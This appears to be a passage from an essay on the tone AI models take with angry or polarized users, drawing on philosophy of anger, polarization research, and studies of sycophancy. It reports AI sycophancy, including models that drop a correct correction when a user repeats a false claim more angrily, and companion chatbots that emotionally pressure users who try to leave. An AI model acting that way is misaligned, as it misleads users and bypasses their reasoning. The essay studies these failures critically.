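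Srinivasan argues that apt anger has a value of its own, somewhat like the appreciation of beauty, because it is a way of feeling an injustice as well as knowing about it. Expressing anger is also a way to call on others to recognize the wrong. Someone who dismisses an angry woman as shrill attributes her anger to her character and so avoids discussing her reasons. An assistant that treats anger only as something to manage does something similar, even if its tone is gentle. Srinivasan also thinks it unrealistic to let people feel anger but forbid them to express it, since for many people a raised voice is part of being angry.

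This is a strong objection to an assistant that asks users to calm down or helps them less until they do. Victims of injustice often have to choose between apt anger and improving their situation, and Srinivasan calls having to make this choice affective injustice. An assistant that gave calm users better help would add to that injustice. The objection is weaker against an assistant that stays calm itself. All four replies state that the office ignored two warnings, which is the recognition that people who are aptly angry want. None of them comments on how the user wrote.

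Some philosophers reject the defense of anger. Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, accepts that there is something rational about an accurate view of wrongdoing but argues that people should still give anger up. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds Srinivasan persuasive but notes that judging whether anger is apt requires an independent theory of morality. That requirement matters more for an assistant than for a friend. Few users would object if an assistant agreed that an office shouldn't ignore warnings, but if it told people that their anger about abortion was justified, it would be taking a side on abortion. It can call something wrong when nearly everyone agrees, and on divisive issues it can say that it understands why someone with the user's beliefs would be angry.

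### When is less polarization worse?

Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that researchers treat polarization as a threat to democracy because they overlook inequality. Groups that demand equal standing threaten the status of dominant groups, which often resist, so a movement such as Black Lives Matter can increase polarization while making a country more democratic. Feeling thermometers don't account for this, because they give the same score to a racial justice activist who dislikes white supremacists and a white supremacist who dislikes activists. Kreiss and McGregor also warn that platforms that reduce emotional content may weaken movements that rely on moral language.

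Hruschka and Appel accept much of this. They chose issues such as the budget deficit and energy policy partly because moderation on these seemed a reasonable democratic goal. They see no merit in depolarizing a debate in which one side's views are racist, sexist or homophobic. In such a debate, a depolarizing chatbot could persuade people that the outlook of those who oppress a minority has some value.

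Stray and colleagues defend equal treatment of the two sides. Equal approval gives a minority more weight than its numbers would, which often helps the weaker group. An assistant that openly favored one side, even the weaker one, would drive the other side to a different source of information. People also disagree about which side has the power. Stray and colleagues call equality a starting point and allow that one side's approval may sometimes deserve more weight.

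A developer can avoid part of the dispute by aiming only to remove mistaken reasons for hostility. In the ballot example, the user may hate the other party for a theft that didn't happen, and learning the facts would remove that reason. If the other party had tried to stop people from voting, learning the facts would leave the hostility in place, as it should.

But a listening tone also makes people feel warmer towards their opponents, whatever those opponents have done. If it were the default, it would presumably do so even when the opponents want to deny the user equal rights. This drawback is modest, since the effect is small and may fade within weeks. The benefit is uncertain too, since Kreiss and McGregor cite research in which reducing polarization did not change antidemocratic attitudes.

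### Can courtesy make a false claim sound reasonable?

The phrase "I see the result differently" could suggest that an election's outcome is a matter of opinion. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' research often took even neutral replies as approval. Some of Stray and colleagues' participants complained of false balance even when the question was about values, where presenting two sides is easiest to defend.

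The best remedy is for assistants to be tentative about motives and values but definite about settled facts. The respectful reply agrees only with the part of the complaint that is true, and after the soft phrase it says plainly that the ballots did not decide the election. Developers could test this approach by asking users afterwards what the assistant had said about the alleged theft. If many users answered that the assistant had called the matter undecided, the wording would have failed, even if they found it pleasant.

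Training a model to validate feelings without being sycophantic is harder than writing one reply that does so. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for sycophancy and separately for failure to validate feelings appropriately. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy but made seven of the eight models worse at validating feelings. In a smaller test of four assistants, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of them worse at validating feelings.

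Telling a model to be accurate therefore isn't enough, and neither is telling it to be kind. Developers have to train and score accuracy and kindness separately. They also need to use long conversations, because 94% of the sycophantic failures in *FIGS* came after the first reply. A model may correct the claim about the stolen election, then accept it when the user repeats it more angrily.

### When does warmth become manipulation?

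Warmth can lower a person's resistance, and a developer might use it for that purpose. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and gives people facts and reasons they can examine. Manipulation deliberately gets around their capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Simon similarly distinguishes deception from reasons that people can inspect and reject.

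Manipulation in this sense is harmful even when it fails, because the manipulator disregards the person's reasoning. It is also harmful when it leads someone to a true conclusion, as it would if an assistant pretended to share a user's politics to correct a false belief.

Forbidding all influence would be a mistake because, as Stray and colleagues point out, an assistant that never persuaded anyone would have to hide the facts most likely to change people's minds. Kindness is not always manipulation, either. A courteous sentence may help an angry person keep reading until they reach the evidence, which they can still reject.

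Two checks help to tell these cases apart. The first is to delete the warm sentences and see whether a good reason remains. The warm reply about the ballots passes because it still gives the count and the margin. A reply that said only "I care about you, and I promise nobody stole it" would fail. The second check is to tell users what the tone is for. Costello and colleagues' chatbot was not clearly less persuasive when users were told that it aimed to persuade them, so a developer with good evidence has little to gain from secrecy. However, nobody has tested a disclosure about warmth.

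User complaints are a poor guide to whether a tone is manipulative. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) studied apps whose chatbots put emotional pressure on people who were trying to leave. Coercive messages increased the risk of a backlash against the company, but appeals to the fear of missing out and remarks that the user was leaving too soon did not clearly do so, perhaps because their polite and positive tone hid the pressure. Developers need to measure both how often a model uses manipulative phrases and how much it changes people's beliefs or behavior, because the first did not consistently predict the second in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments.

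### One manner for everyone

A popular assistant can influence opinion in a way that no single adviser can, even if its effect on each person is small. Suppose that every human adviser's manner pushes clients' opinions slightly, by a typical 2 points on a 100-point scale, and that the direction varies at random. Across 10,000 advisers with equal numbers of clients, the pushes nearly cancel out:

typical average push: 2 / √10,000 = 0.02 points

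If one assistant serves all those clients, nothing cancels out, and everyone gets the same 2-point push.

The figures are invented, and Kalla's eight-week experiment suggests that influence is much weaker in ordinary use than in the laboratory. Simon also argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But Simon's argument is less reassuring about an assistant's default tone, because people come to a popular assistant on their own.

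Fisher and colleagues suggest having AI systems with different leanings so that none dominates. Stray and colleagues worry that hostile groups could each trust their own AI, leaving no shared source. For tone, the two aims are compatible, because assistants could differ in manner, or let users set it, while reporting the same facts, such as how many ballots were returned.

Variety would also help with differences between cultures. Most experiments on tone recruited Americans or Britons. Hedging that sounds open-minded to them could sound evasive elsewhere, and a direct "you're wrong" might seem rude or refreshingly honest, depending on the culture. Srinivasan notes that some cultures teach children never to raise their voices in anger, so a furious message may mean different things from different people. In experiments on manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences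 between the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and they warn that results from one region may not hold in another.

### Which rules can the evidence support?

Every rule about tone combines a prediction about its effects with a judgment about what is good. When almost everyone shares the judgment, the evidence nearly settles whether to adopt the rule, but people disagree about some rules only because they disagree about what is good.

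| Rule | What the evidence shows | What it leaves to values |
|---|---|---|
| Don't insult users | hostile replies lose the benefits of civil ones and draw ruder answers | very little |
| Recheck accuracy after any change of tone | some ways of adding warmth increase errors | whether accuracy matters more than comfort |
| State disagreement openly | people can mistake courtesy or neutrality for agreement | very little, on questions of fact |
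| Acknowledge feelings | validation lowers anger slightly, with mixed effects on trust | whether the anger ought to fall |
| Try to warm users towards opponents | a listening tone does so briefly | whether those opponents deserve it |
| Let users choose the tone | untested | how far choice should extend to flattery |

The first three rules are reasonable requirements for any assistant, whichever of the four tones it uses. They rule out contempt, as well as warmth that a developer hasn't tested for accuracy, but they allow both detachment and listening. The case for making listening the default also depends on the judgment that people who disagree should usually be able to keep talking. Someone who thinks an assistant shouldn't influence how citizens feel about one another could accept the same evidence and choose detachment.

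Stray and colleagues' method is one way to make that choice less arbitrary. Researchers could show people on both sides of an issue the same facts in several tones and find which one both sides approve of most equally. The answer would carry more authority than a company's own preference. Srinivasan's objection would still apply, because a comfortable majority may approve of a calm tone precisely when a minority has good reason to be angry.
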